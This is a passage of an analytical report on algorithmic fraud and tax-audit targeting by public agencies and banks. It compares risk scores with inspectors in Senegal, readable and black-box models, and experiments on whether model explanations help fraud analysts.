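They first combined each firm's tax declarations with records from customs, public procurement and, in later years, the firm's trading partners, then calculated ten indicators from these data. Four measure discrepancies between a firm's declarations and other parties' records. For example, if an importer declares sales of 200 million francs but customs recorded imports worth 300 million, the firm has probably left out some sales. The other six measure anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of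 similar firms in the same line of business.

A discrepancy receives 1 to 10 points, depending on its size compared with other firms' discrepancies. An anomaly receives a point if the firm is in the most extreme tenth of its group. The researchers gave discrepancies more weight, because an unusually low profit may only mean that the firm had a bad year or a bad manager. With *s* for the points on indicator *k* in year *t*, *w* for the indicator's weight and *u* for the year's,

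risk score = sum over four years of *u*ₜ × (sum over ten indicators of *w*ₖ × *s*ₖₜ)

Recent years count slightly more. The researchers set the weights by judgement, as Dutch officials had done for DUO's profile, instead of learning them from data. They wanted inspectors to understand why a firm had a high score, and they had few digitised audit results to train a model on. A random forest they tried at an early stage predicted past evasion about as accurately as the hand-built indicators.

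### Half the programme for the score, half for the inspectors

The experiment covered full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and desk audits, which a single inspector does from the office. For full audits, the inspectors first proposed their half of the programme. The other half consisted of the firms ranked highest by the score in each tax centre, excluding any the inspectors had already picked. Desk audits followed the same plan, except that a small share went to firms selected at random. A committee removed some recently audited firms and a few state-owned companies from the lists.

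This score was compared with inspectors' own choices of firms, a much harder test than most fraud models are given. Rotterdam and Britain's DWP compared their models with random selection.

The score did worse than the inspectors at choosing audits. In the current version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit if the score had chosen it. The score's audits also detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. The researchers found no reduction in corruption from taking the choice away from officials, though supporters of algorithms often hope for one. Firms rated the score's audits less favourably than the inspectors', according to the International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI*.

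The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Brockmeyer (2024) still reported in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* that the two methods detected similar amounts of evasion. Bachas and colleagues put the score's shortfall at 89% in a version circulated in 2025, then revised it to 47%. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the code for a World Bank review, also titled *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, and reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper. This rules out copying errors but doesn't show whether a different reasonable analysis would have given 30% or 60%.

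### Why the inspectors did better

Inspectors know things about firms that aren't in any database. They specialise by industry or district, and may have heard that a shop is always full or that its owner has just built a second house. Bachas (2018) wrote in *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* that discretion lets inspectors use such soft information but risks misjudgement, bias and corruption. The inspectors and the score picked very few of the same firms, so they must have used different criteria.

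A simpler advantage is that inspectors chose bigger firms. In the 2022 draft, whose results were preliminary, Bachas and colleagues found that the inspectors' firms declared at least 50% more turnover on average than those the score selected. The two methods uncovered about the same amount of evasion as a share of turnover. The score treated low declared turnover as a warning sign, which favoured small firms. It was designed to find firms whose figures look wrong, while the experiment also measured how much money the audits found. This is the same difference as between Rosa D. and Victor H., and some of the inspectors' lead may come from aiming to find more money. Multiplying each firm's score by its turnover would have been just as transparent and might have narrowed the gap.

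The data were also limited. The score relies on contradictions between two records, so it can do little with only one, and only about 28% of taxpayers appeared in the records from customs, procurement or trading partners. According to the same preliminary results, the score was more likely than the inspectors to uncover evasion among these firms and less likely among the others.

Finally, inspectors may have put less effort into cases they hadn't chosen, which the spreadsheets labelled "New methods". The director general told them to work through their lists in a random order, but nobody could enforce this, and their pay and careers didn't depend on following it. Firm size doesn't fully explain why they skipped the score's cases, because in the draft they were less likely to start these audits even when the firms were equally large.

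This last explanation is hard to separate from private knowledge. An inspector who ignores a firm on the list may be lazy, or may know that the firm closed last year. Hiding how cases were selected, as DWP does with requests for Universal Credit advances, would help distinguish the two. Senegal could have given each inspector an unlabelled mixture of firms chosen by colleagues and by the score. Without such a test, we can't treat the 47% as a pure measure of who is better at spotting evasion. Bachas and colleagues consider the results consistent with the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

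### What machine learning would have added

The researchers built the algorithm by hand, which may have handicapped it. To check, they later trained a random forest on the audit results and concluded that even machine learning would only "moderately" have raised the evasion detected. Using a simple score in Senegal therefore sacrificed only a modest amount of predictive power. The missing information probably mattered more than the formula, since a forest can't learn from a second house that appears in no record. However, the forest was trained on audits that inspectors had chosen to carry out, so the estimate also reflects their selection and any lack of effort.

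Research from Italy is more encouraging for machine learning. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits of sole proprietors with cases chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. This is compatible with the Senegalese result, because Italy has data on every sole proprietor's return and the calculation keeps the best 90% of existing audits, whereas Senegal handed over half of its programme. The Italian estimate is also calculated from past records, and it assumes that officials would pursue the algorithm's cases as they pursue their own, which didn't happen in Senegal. In India, too, according to the International Growth Centre, a model accurately identified fake firms that sell invoices for tax fraud, but enforcement didn't necessarily improve, partly because the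 model's criteria for a suspicious firm didn't match what officials could prove in law.

In another Senegalese experiment, the tax administration valued property in Dakar for a new tax roll. Officials estimated the values freely in 48 neighbourhoods. In 48 others, according to the World Bank, they entered 18 visible features of each property, such as a balcony or the type of fence, and an algorithm calculated the value from these, the location and the built area. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, found that the rule-based valuations were better, and that the officials' errors came from limited knowledge rather than collusion with owners. Most of what determines a house's value can be seen from the street and recorded on a form, whereas an inspector who knows the trade has a better chance than a formula of guessing where a firm's unreported sales are.

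## Tests of readable and opaque models on the same data

The Senegalese and Italian studies compared formulas with officials, but an agency that has already decided to rank its cases by formula needs to know how many frauds it would miss by choosing a formula that people can read. The evidence from Rotterdam and Amsterdam can't show this, so researchers have to train readable and opaque models on the same records and test them on the same cases.

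### Why a readable model might be just as good

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that complex models often do no better than much simpler ones on structured records with meaningful, well-prepared variables, such as earnings, age or the date of the last review. The claim does not cover photographs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

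Many different models usually fit the same records almost equally well. If 6% of the 20,000 past checks at Anna K.'s agency found an overpayment, her scorecard was based on records with 1,200 overpayments. It gave 8 points for a new bank account and 6 for a new address. Since people often change banks when they move, a card with those two numbers swapped would probably predict about as well, and so might one that dropped the address and gave 11 points for the bank account. The agency can't tell from its records which of these cards predicts best, partly because 1,200 cases are too few and partly because some causes of overpayment, such as a misread form, aren't recorded in any database.

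Statisticians call a set of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. Rudin argues that a large set includes models of many kinds and so probably contains at least one that people can read. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it does not prove that one exists for every dataset. Rudin concedes that finding one can take more computing and expert work than training a black box.

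One of Rudin's examples is a rule list, a series of if-then conditions that an algorithm selects from data. The first condition that applies decides the case. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula. That is impressive for such a short list, but matching one commercial product is easier than matching the best black box anyone could train.

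### What a short model can miss

Many people expect readable models to perform worse than opaque ones. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* describes a trade-off between performance and explainability as common, especially for neural networks. There are also some specific reasons to expect one in fraud detection.

Suppose a new address and a new bank account are each harmless, but both in the same week often mean that a criminal has taken over the claim. A scorecard adds points for each fact separately, so it must give either too many points to thousands of people who have simply moved or too few to the combination. Boosted trees can find the combination by themselves. Other frauds are visible only across claims. If 40 claimants are paid into one bank account, each file may look normal. Fraudsters also change their methods. *The accuracy versus interpretability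 trade-off in fraud detection model* (2021), a review of bank fraud by Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues, describes them as constantly testing the system for gaps, while fixed rules hardly adapt.

A readable model can handle the first two problems if someone anticipates them. A developer can add "moved and changed banks in the same week" as a variable, or count the claims that share an account. Rule E-07 already combines three conditions.

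New methods of fraud are a problem for both kinds of model, since the past cases used to train a black box don't include them either. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues warn that a trained model's performance falls quickly unless someone retrains it. A black box that updates itself continuously has an advantage here over a score like the French one, whose weights the fund deliberately keeps fixed for years.

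Agarwal raises a theoretical objection to simple models in *Trade-offs between fairness and interpretability in machine learning*, showing within a formal framework that every simple classifier can be replaced by a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. In principle, then, choosing a simple model always sacrifices some fairness and accuracy. But the improvement may be tiny, and an algorithm trained on a few thousand records may not find the better model. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, favour a compromise in which experts write rules and developers train a neural network to follow them, though they add that most working versions are still demonstrations.

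### School failures and house prices

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It’s Just Not That Simple* (2022), tested the trade-off on two problems that resemble a public agency's work. In one, a school has extra tutoring for a quarter of its students and wants to know who will fail. The data cover 1,044 Portuguese students. In the other, tax assessors can inspect a quarter of the houses in an American county and want to find those worth at least $645,000, using 21,613 sales. The researchers trained three black boxes and four readable models on each. The strongest black box was a set of boosted trees, and the closest readable rival was usually logistic regression:

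| Measure | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Students: all predictions correct | 89% | 88% |
| Students: hit rate in the top 10% | 91% | 92% |
| Students: hit rate in the top 25% | 77% | 77% |
| Houses: all predictions correct | 89% | 88% |
| Houses: hit rate in the top 10% | 95% | 94% |
| Houses: hit rate in the top 25% | 85% | 75% |

Readable and opaque models practically tie in five of the six rows. (The student records included absences and failed courses from the year the models had to predict, which made the task easier for all of them.) Bell and colleagues conclude from the last row, the exception, that black boxes may do better when an agency can act on only a limited number of cases.

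That 85% is hard to reconcile with their other figures. About a quarter of the houses are above the price threshold, and the assessors inspect a quarter of all houses. If *N* is the number of houses and *H* the number of expensive ones among those inspected, then

hit rate = *H* / (0.25·*N*)

recall = *H* / (0.25·*N*)

The hit rate and recall must be equal, apart from rounding. For logistic regression, they are 75% and 74%. For the boosted trees, Bell and colleagues report a hit rate of 85% but a recall of 77%. The other two black boxes have hit rates of 77% or 78% and almost the same recall, so the correct hit rate for the boosted trees is probably 77% too. If so, they outperform logistic regression by two or three percentage points instead of ten.

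#### How well people understood the models

Bell and colleagues also showed the models to 336 people who worked in education or real estate. Each person saw one black-box model (a random forest, with or without SHAP explanations) and one readable model (a linear formula or a decision tree diagram). They then had to predict each model's output for a given student or house and name the variable that mattered most to the model overall.

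On average, people did no better with the readable models and found those models more confusing. People had the most trouble with the tree diagram. In the housing study, only 20 of the 76 people who saw it correctly named the most important variable, an official grade for the quality of the house, compared with 71 of the 84 who saw the linear formula and 75 of the 88 who saw SHAP. Many of those who saw the tree picked the variable at the top of the diagram instead.

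This result is a reason not to assume that printing a decision tree explains it. It is weaker evidence that black boxes are easy to understand, because all participants, whatever model they saw, also got an overview of how much each variable mattered and could answer the second task from that alone. Those shown the plain random forest had only the overview to read, and just 45 of 72 answered correctly. The tasks also differ from that of Anna K., who has to find the wrong fact in her file and work out whether correcting it would remove the flag.

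### Sixteen years of unemployment audits

The largest test on benefit records comes from the United States, where auditors check a random sample of unemployment claims in every state. Young, Himmelreich and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to identify administrative errors in unemployment insurance*, used about 780,000 of these audits from 2002 to 2018. The auditors had found an overpayment in 9.6% of the claims and an underpayment in 7.6%. Seven models learned from four fifths of the claims and tried to predict the results for the rest. For overpayments, the results were:

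| Model | Type | Hit rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 73.9% | 48.6% |
| Random forest | Many trees | 75.6% | 37.4% |
| TabNet | Deep learning | 62.7% | 40.4% |
| Deep & Cross Network | Deep learning | 71.0% | 29.0% |
| Wide & Deep | Deep learning | 39.4% | 12.2% |
| DeepFM | Deep learning | 27.7% | 16.8% |
| Logistic regression | Readable | 25.0% | 1.5% |

Boosted trees beat all four deep-learning models on both measures, so an agency that wants a black-box model for similar records has little reason to start with deep learning. Young and colleagues call CatBoost explainable "in a limited sense" because it ranks the variables by importance, but people cannot follow how it reaches a particular prediction.

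The last row is only weak evidence against Rudin, because the test put logistic regression at a disadvantage. CatBoost could use categories such as occupation directly. For the other models, the researchers had to turn each category into a separate yes-or-no column, and they then removed some variables to keep the number of columns manageable. Nobody seems to have prepared the variables for the readable model with the care that Rudin assumes.

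The second handicap is the cut-off, because each model assigned every claim to its most likely category. Since 81% of claims had no error, the logistic regression almost always chose "no error". By the published percentages, it flagged about 900 claims in the test data for overpayment, while CatBoost flagged about 9,900. An agency would instead select the same number of top-ranked claims whichever model it used. Black and colleagues did that with the tax audits, and logistic regression reached a hit rate of 85%.

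CatBoost's own results show how much the cut-off matters. Young and colleagues retrained it with a weight for each category,

*w* = *N* / (*k* × *n*)

where *N* is the number of claims, *k* the number of categories (four here) and *n* the number of claims in the category. Rare categories get large weights, so wrongly classifying an overpaid claim now cost the model about eight times as much as wrongly classifying a correct one. Recall for overpayments rose from 49% to 82%, while the hit rate fell from 74% to 34%. The model now flagged about 36,000 claims. It was the same algorithm with the same data, yet this one setting changed its hit rate by more than the choice between boosted trees and most of the neural networks did.

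### Where readable models stood in 2026

A more even contest appears in Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They mainly wanted to compare explanation methods, but as a reference they also trained black boxes and readable models on the same public datasets and repeated each test on 20 random splits. The average AUCs were:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
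| Black boxes (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Additive model with one curve per variable | 0.900 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

The additive model works like Amsterdam's explainable boosting machine, except that it fits smooth curves instead of adding up small trees. It was 0.017 behind the black boxes, and the linear model was 0.034 behind.

The eight datasets behind these numbers cover breast cancer, diabetes, heart disease, speech sounds, biodegradable chemicals, spam, and red and white wine, but not fraud. They have between 270 and 5,404 rows, and the outcome to be predicted occurs in at least 14% of the rows in each. The 0.917 is an average over four types of black box, so an agency that picked the best type for its data would do at least as well. The four did not include newer networks such as TabPFN, which its developers train in advance on millions of artificial tables. The gap to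 the best available black box may therefore be larger than 0.017.

Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions between variables, which an additive model can't represent. An explainable boosting machine that includes a few pairwise interactions might close part of that gap.

The study also contains an argument that matters for anyone who hopes to have both accuracy and explanations. Selbæk and Hammer averaged the black boxes' SHAP values into one curve per variable, added up the curves, and used the sum as a model. Its AUC was 0.895, slightly below that of the additive model they had fitted directly. So an agency that runs a black box but describes it to the public with one curve per variable is describing something no more accurate than a readable model. The black box's extra accuracy comes from exactly the part that the description leaves out. (Anna K.'s own SHAP values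 do add up to her score. It is the general curves that lose the interactions.)

### What an AUC gap of 0.017 is worth

An AUC can't tell an agency how many frauds it will find, as the first section's example of two oddly shaped rankings showed. With an assumption about the shape of the scores, though, it is possible to convert one into the other. Take the same agency, with 100,000 claims, 2,000 frauds and 1,000 checks. Assume that the scores of honest claims follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of fraudulent claims follow another with mean *d* and standard deviation *σ*. Then

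AUC = Φ(*d* / √(1 + *σ*²))

frauds found = 2,000 × [1 − Φ((*t* − *d*) / *σ*)]

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and *t* is the score that exactly 1,000 claims exceed. The AUC and *σ* determine *d*, and *t* follows from the number of checks. The results for two values of *σ* are:

| Spread of the fraud scores | Frauds found at AUC 0.900 | Frauds found at AUC 0.917 |
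|---|---|---|
| Same as for honest claims (*σ* = 1) | 464 | 529 |
| Half as wide again (*σ* = 1.5) | 746 | 801 |

If both models have the same shape, an agency using the black box would find 55 to 65 more frauds a year with the same staff and check that many fewer honest people. This is a meaningful increase of 7% to 14% in frauds found.

But the rows differ far more than the columns. With a wider spread, some frauds are blatant and rank at the top of the list, where the agency looks, while others are almost perfectly disguised and rank so low that it would never have looked at them anyway. A readable model with the wider spread and an AUC of 0.900 would find 217 more frauds than a black box with the narrower spread and an AUC of 0.917.

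These numbers are only an illustration, because real scores rarely follow bell curves. But they show why an agency should compare models by counting hits among the cases it can check. In Bell and colleagues' data, both models did almost equally well in the top tenth of the ranking.

### Rules learned from cheque fraud

Only one of these tests both uses confirmed fraud and includes written rules, and it comes from a French bank. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues report that the bank had been using hand-written rules to stop suspicious cheque deposits. Only three employees knew the exact criteria, which they kept secret and adjusted whenever they thought fraudsters had changed their methods. The anti-fraud department could handle 30 alerts a day, and the bank still lost several million euros a year.

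The researchers wanted to replace these rules with better ones that people could still read. They started with 343,609 deposits, of which about 0.1% were fraudulent, and left out small amounts that weren't worth investigating. They worked with the bank's experts to choose 130 features that an investigator would understand. An algorithm called Q-Finder then searched nine months of deposits for short combinations of conditions that were common among frauds.

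This produced many overlapping rules with too many false alarms. To choose among them, the researchers looked for the combination of rules with the best value of a measure that balances hit rate *h* and recall *r*:

F = (1 + *β*²) × *h* × *r* / (*β*² × *h* + *r*)

They give *β* = 3 as an example, which makes recall count for much more than the hit rate. That suits a bank that can lose a lot of money to a missed fraud, while a false alarm takes a few minutes and delays a cheque. A benefits agency might prefer a smaller *β*, because a false alarm could stop someone's rent money.

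In the three test months, the system had a recall of 77.8% and a hit rate of 5.6%, or about 17 false alarms for each fraud. Only 0.1% of cases were fraudulent, so this hit rate is still 56 times better than random selection. If deposits were spread evenly over the year, the system would raise roughly 13 alerts a day, well within the department's capacity. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues don't make clear whether these figures are for the rules alone or for the rules together with a black-box score.

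Each month, the rules caught most of the frauds that the black box, a set of boosted trees, caught at a cut-off of 50%. Using both caught more than either alone and added only a few alerts a day. The bank could therefore use the rules to explain most alerts and the black box's score to rank them. An increase in alerts raised only by the score could signal that it was time to learn new rules.

The result supports Rudin, with some reservations. Three of the four researchers work for Quinten, the consulting firm that developed the rule method. The comparison relies on fraud counts in a chart for one bank, with no test on data from elsewhere. Cheque fraud is also easier to learn from than benefit fraud, because most successful cheque frauds eventually show up as a loss to the bank, while a benefits agency may never discover fraud in the cases it didn't check.

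### Learned rules are not hand-written rules

On paper, a rule from Q-Finder and a rule like E-07 can look identical. Both have a few conditions joined by AND, and both can carry a stored explanation. But an algorithm kept the first because it had caught frauds in thousands of past cases, while an official wrote the second because it seemed sensible or because the law required it. Evidence that learned rules can match black boxes therefore says nothing in favour of hand-written ones. At the French bank it points the other way, because the learned rules were meant to replace hand-written rules that weren't precise enough. (The researchers give no hit rate for the old rules, so the size of the improvement is unknown.)

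The Dutch student profile and the French benefits score differ in the same way, since only the French one came from data.

Hand-written criteria can perform well, as Senegal's score did when compared with a random forest. But that score gave extra weight to mismatches between two records, the kind of evidence that requires the least statistical analysis. An agency can test its own rules by running them and a learned model on the same random control sample, then comparing the number of correct flags when both flag the same number of cases.

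### How few tests use government fraud records

None of these comparisons shows whether readable models predict benefit fraud as well as opaque ones. Bell and colleagues used data on grades and house prices, Selbæk and Hammer used data on wine and spam, and Nesvijevskaia and colleagues used real fraud cases, but from a bank. Young and colleagues used real benefit claims, but their target was any wrong payment, including the agency's own mistakes, and their only readable model was poorly prepared. The American tax audits come closest, but they too recorded missing tax rather than intent. None of the tests compares an explainable boosting machine with a black box on government fraud records. Amsterdam's pilot used such a machine but compared it with caseworkers.

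Some agencies already have suitable data from their yearly random checks. The French fund or DWP could train a scorecard, an explainable boosting machine and boosted trees on the same files, and also test its hand-written rules on them.

Even these samples contain few of the top-ranked files, which matter most. The top 1% of the French fund's 6,000 files is 60 files. If a model's true hit rate among them were 50%, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 23 to 37 hits, so one year's sample couldn't distinguish it from a model with a hit rate of 55%. Pooling ten years of samples would reduce the margin of error to about 4 percentage points, but the benefit rules, and probably the frauds, would have changed over that time.

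## What investigators do with an explained flag

A better ranking doesn't help investigators find more fraud if they don't open the cases, and Senegal's inspectors often skipped the firms selected by score. An explanation might persuade investigators to take a flag seriously, and it should also help them notice when a flag is wrong. To find out whether it does either, researchers have to watch investigators at work, which they didn't need to do to compare models.

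### How flags reach Belgian inspectors

For *Balancing fraud analytics with legal requirements*, Simonofski, Tombal and colleagues interviewed 21 people who worked on fraud detection in Belgium's federal finance ministry and social security institutions in 2020.

In the finance ministry, tax inspectors first describe a type of suspicious taxpayer. Data miners then search the ministry's records for matches, sometimes with an algorithm that suggests which facts best identify the type, and produce a shortlist. Staff add information from other sources and decide which cases to open. They often investigate only some of the cases at first, tell the data miners whether the flags were useful, and investigate more of the list if they were. About 80% of VAT fraud cases come from data mining, compared with only about 20% in direct taxation, where inspectors mostly follow their own leads.

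The interviewees said they don't use black boxes to select cases, because they must be able to explain why they suspect someone. Data miners described their methods as "simple but effective" and said they could name the indicators and the technique behind every flag. In social security, inspectors turn their experience of past cases into indicators, and the software searches for these in data on employers and health institutions.

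To check people on benefits, the institutions mostly compare databases. If someone who claims unemployment benefit has a professional income, the software can block the payment automatically. If the conflict emerges only after the payment, an official must hear the person before making any decision and give legal and factual reasons for it.

The agencies meet many of their other legal duties through permissions. Before starting a project, the finance ministry's data miners state its purpose on a form, which the president of the ministry's executive committee has to approve. Every three months, the head of the data miners checks whether the project still needs the data. Analysts in social security work with pseudonyms and learn a suspect's identity only after a risk analysis. One institution asked for applicants' IP addresses to check whether they were in Belgium, but the request was refused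 as disproportionate.

### What explainability costs, according to the officials

The interviewees weren't sure that simple methods would remain good enough. As fraud becomes more complex, an agency that uses only explainable rules may miss more of it, and an agency without its own specialists may have to buy software it can't explain.

Tax inspectors already use commercial AI tools to search suspects' files, though the tools are something of a black box to them. The inspectors expect suppliers to answer their questions to keep them as customers, but Simonofski and colleagues warn that a supplier could refuse on grounds of commercial secrecy. The researchers suggest using explainable methods to select cases and trying out advanced ones only within a particular investigation. This is sensible because an inspector can read a suspicious invoice without knowing how the software found it.

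Belgian customs has gone further towards automation. Its model learns from inspectors' feedback and produces hundreds of updated selection rules every day. Even if each rule is readable, nobody could write a reasoned explanation for all of them in time. Simonofski and colleagues fear that, after further staff cuts, the remaining inspectors would follow the rules without questioning them because they have quotas to meet and no time.

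Officials also worried that full explanations would help fraudsters. So far this issue has rarely come up in tax cases, because suspects seldom ask why the ministry selected them and instead ask how it calculated the amount it is claiming. People whom an investigation clears never learn that they were flagged, so they can't object if the same mistake leads to another flag. Simonofski and colleagues expect inspectors' feedback to weed out bad indicators quickly.

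Nobody tested that expectation or measured how often the flags were right. The interviewees were managers, IT specialists and lawyers, and none was listed as an inspector. Their accounts are good evidence of how the agencies organised the work, but weak evidence that the simple methods are effective or that inspectors make good use of the reasons.

### Three analysts at an online shop

The experiments that measured decisions come from private companies fighting payment fraud, so their results may not carry over to public agencies. A payment analyst usually decides within about a minute, while a benefits investigator may ask for documents and wait weeks for them.

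*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment at an online shop that scores every purchase with a random forest. The shop's three professional fraud analysts review purchases about which the model is uncertain. In the experiment, they first saw only the data, such as the addresses and the card's history, then the data with the score, and finally the data with the score and a post-hoc explanation. The explanation listed the six variables that had contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. It came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, another method for dividing a tree-based model's score among its variables.

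Half of the purchases in this experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those the analysts normally review. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) therefore repeated the experiment with the real share of fraud. The researchers used the same three analysts and purchases the analysts hadn't seen, with 500 per condition instead of 200 or 300. The analysts could also pass a purchase to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. The researchers added two placebos, one with randomly chosen variables and one with irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

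| What the analysts saw | Correct, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Correct, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 51 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 58 |
| Data, score and random variables | not tested | | 82.7% | 56 |
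| Data, score and irrelevant variables | not tested | | 81.2% | 62 |

In 2021, the analysts decided faster with explanations than with the data alone, but no more accurately. In 2022, none of the explanations significantly improved on the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down. Explanations made of random variables worked about as well as real ones.

The score itself lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the artificially high share of fraud in 2021 misled the analysts, who were used to much less. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, since an analyst who approved everything in 2022 would have been right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than any of the seven results in the table.

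For this reason, the 2022 study also estimated what the mistakes cost the shop. With the researchers' assumptions, rejecting a legitimate $100 purchase costs $80 in lost business, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. They divided the total by the full worth of the legitimate customers, whose future purchases they valued at three times the present one:

loss = (0.8 × legitimate value rejected + 3 × fraudulent value approved) / (4 × all legitimate value)

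The loss was 9.5% with the data alone, 8.9% with the score, and between 9.7% and 11.6% with the real explanations. These differences could all be due to chance. If frauds and legitimate purchases were equally large on average, approving everything would have cost about 13%, so the analysts did reduce the loss.

The score's clearest benefit was speed, but most of the time saved came from analysts referring fewer purchases. The times for 2022 include ten minutes for every purchase an analyst referred. When analysts could see the score, the share they referred fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase.

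The explanations made the analysts more confident but didn't improve their decisions. The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Their confidence fell again with the placebos, so they noticed something was wrong with those explanations, but their results hardly changed.

Three analysts is a very small sample, even if they were the shop's whole team. They also went through the conditions in a fixed order, so they may have become better at ignoring explanations by the time they reached the placebos. And they saw only purchases from the middle of the range, where the model's predictions were uncertain. An explanation might be more useful for a flag with strong evidence behind it.

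### Showing how similar cases turned out

In interviews after the 2022 experiment, the analysts said they would trust explanations more if they could see how accurate explanations had been in earlier cases. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, had already built something similar for analysts at Rabobank, a Dutch bank. For each new alert, their software finds the most similar past cases and draws them as dots around it. The distance between dots shows how similar the cases are, and the colour shows whether a case turned out to be fraud.

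The researchers tried several definitions of similarity. On most of their datasets, the best definition was having similar SHAP values, meaning that the model had scored the cases for similar reasons. The model may score two payments very differently if one is just above $10,000 and the other just below, even if they are otherwise alike.

They tested the method mainly on simulated users. A simulated user's suspicion is the share of similar cases that were fraudulent, with closer cases counting for more. If *d* is the distance to a past case and *y* is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise,

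suspicion = sum of (*y* / *d*) / sum of (1 / *d*)

Suppose an alert has four neighbours: a fraud at distance 1, two honest payments at distance 2, and another fraud at distance 4. If each neighbour is weighted by the inverse of its distance, the suspicion is 1.25 / 2.25, or 56%. It is above 50% because the nearest case was a fraud. On the bank's data, ranking alerts by suspicion usually worked better than ranking them by the model's own score, provided the user looked at about 20 or more neighbours. On one of the three other datasets, it worked worse.

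The simulation can't show that people would make better decisions, because the simulated user is just a formula. The bank could run it automatically without showing anyone the dots. The result does suggest that the outcomes of similar cases contain information that is missing from the score.

Only four real analysts tried the software, and they rated its usefulness at 5.6 out of 7 on average. But nobody measured their decisions, and the analysts at the online shop also thought more highly of their information when it included explanations that didn't help them. Weerts and colleagues report that in their earlier study, SHAP explanations alone had not led to better decisions.

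A benefits agency could give its investigators a simple version of this information by printing the rule's record on each flag, for example that 90 of the last 200 flags from rule E-07 led to a correction. An investigator would then know how far to trust the rule in general, but not whether Anna K.'s employer had mistyped a figure.

### Believing a wrong flag and ignoring a right one

Ugale (2026) describes two habits that can spoil examiners' work with AI: relying too much on a risk score and gravitating towards the kinds of fraud they already know. Ugale heads a non-profit called the Program Integrity Alliance and wrote the article, *Bias in the Loop*, for the summer journal of AGA, an American association for government accountants. Ugale regards both habits as predictable ways of deciding under pressure and wants agencies to design for them. Pilots and audits should therefore examine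 how people use a tool as well as the accuracy of its model. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits much of the evidence.

Investigators who rely too much on a system will accept wrong flags, and a plausible reason can make this worse. SHAP describes how the model arrived at its score, and the description is just as neat when the score is wrong. In a medical experiment, clinicians diagnosed patients with help from a systematically biased AI, and explanations of its predictions did little to alert them to the bias. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, they were right in 61.7% of cases with the predictions alone and in 63.9% when they also saw explanations. Both figures were below their accuracy without the AI, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

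Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct flag because it comes without a reason, or with one that doesn't match their experience. One of the analysts at the online shop stopped using explanations that didn't make sense and became much faster. This saves time when the explanation is bad, but a new type of fraud, which looks strange to everyone at first, may then get less attention than a familiar one.

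Persuading investigators to act on more flags cures the second mistake at the price of the first. Take 1,000 flags, of which 270 are correct, as in the first section's example. Suppose investigators have no reasons to go on and pursue half of the correct flags and half of the wrong ones:

| | Correct flags pursued | Wrong flags pursued | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons, half of all flags pursued | 135 | 365 | 27% |
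| Equally plausible reasons for all flags, 80% pursued | 216 | 584 | 27% |
| Reasons that expose some wrong flags | 216 | 365 | 37% |

In the second row, the reasons lead to 81 more hits and 219 more fruitless investigations. The agency could have achieved the same result by ordering its staff to pursue more flags. The reasons help investigators tell correct flags from wrong ones only in the third row.

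In the 2022 experiment, the explanations may have made the analysts more lenient but no better at telling frauds from legitimate purchases. With the score alone, they rejected 49% of the frauds and 12% of the legitimate purchases. With real explanations, they rejected 38% to 41% of the frauds and 8% to 12% of the legitimate purchases. Each condition included only about 75 frauds, though, so the drop could be due to chance.

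### Stored reasons and post-hoc reasons

None of these experiments compared a stored explanation of a rule with a post-hoc explanation. Jesus and colleagues couldn't change the shop's model, so they tested only methods that can be added to a black box. Amarasinghe and colleagues left readable models to future research.

Stored explanations may do better, since the analysts at the shop wanted explanations they could easily check against other data. Rule E-07 points an investigator to two earnings figures and a missing report, whereas "+5 points for the time since the last review" offers nothing comparable to check.

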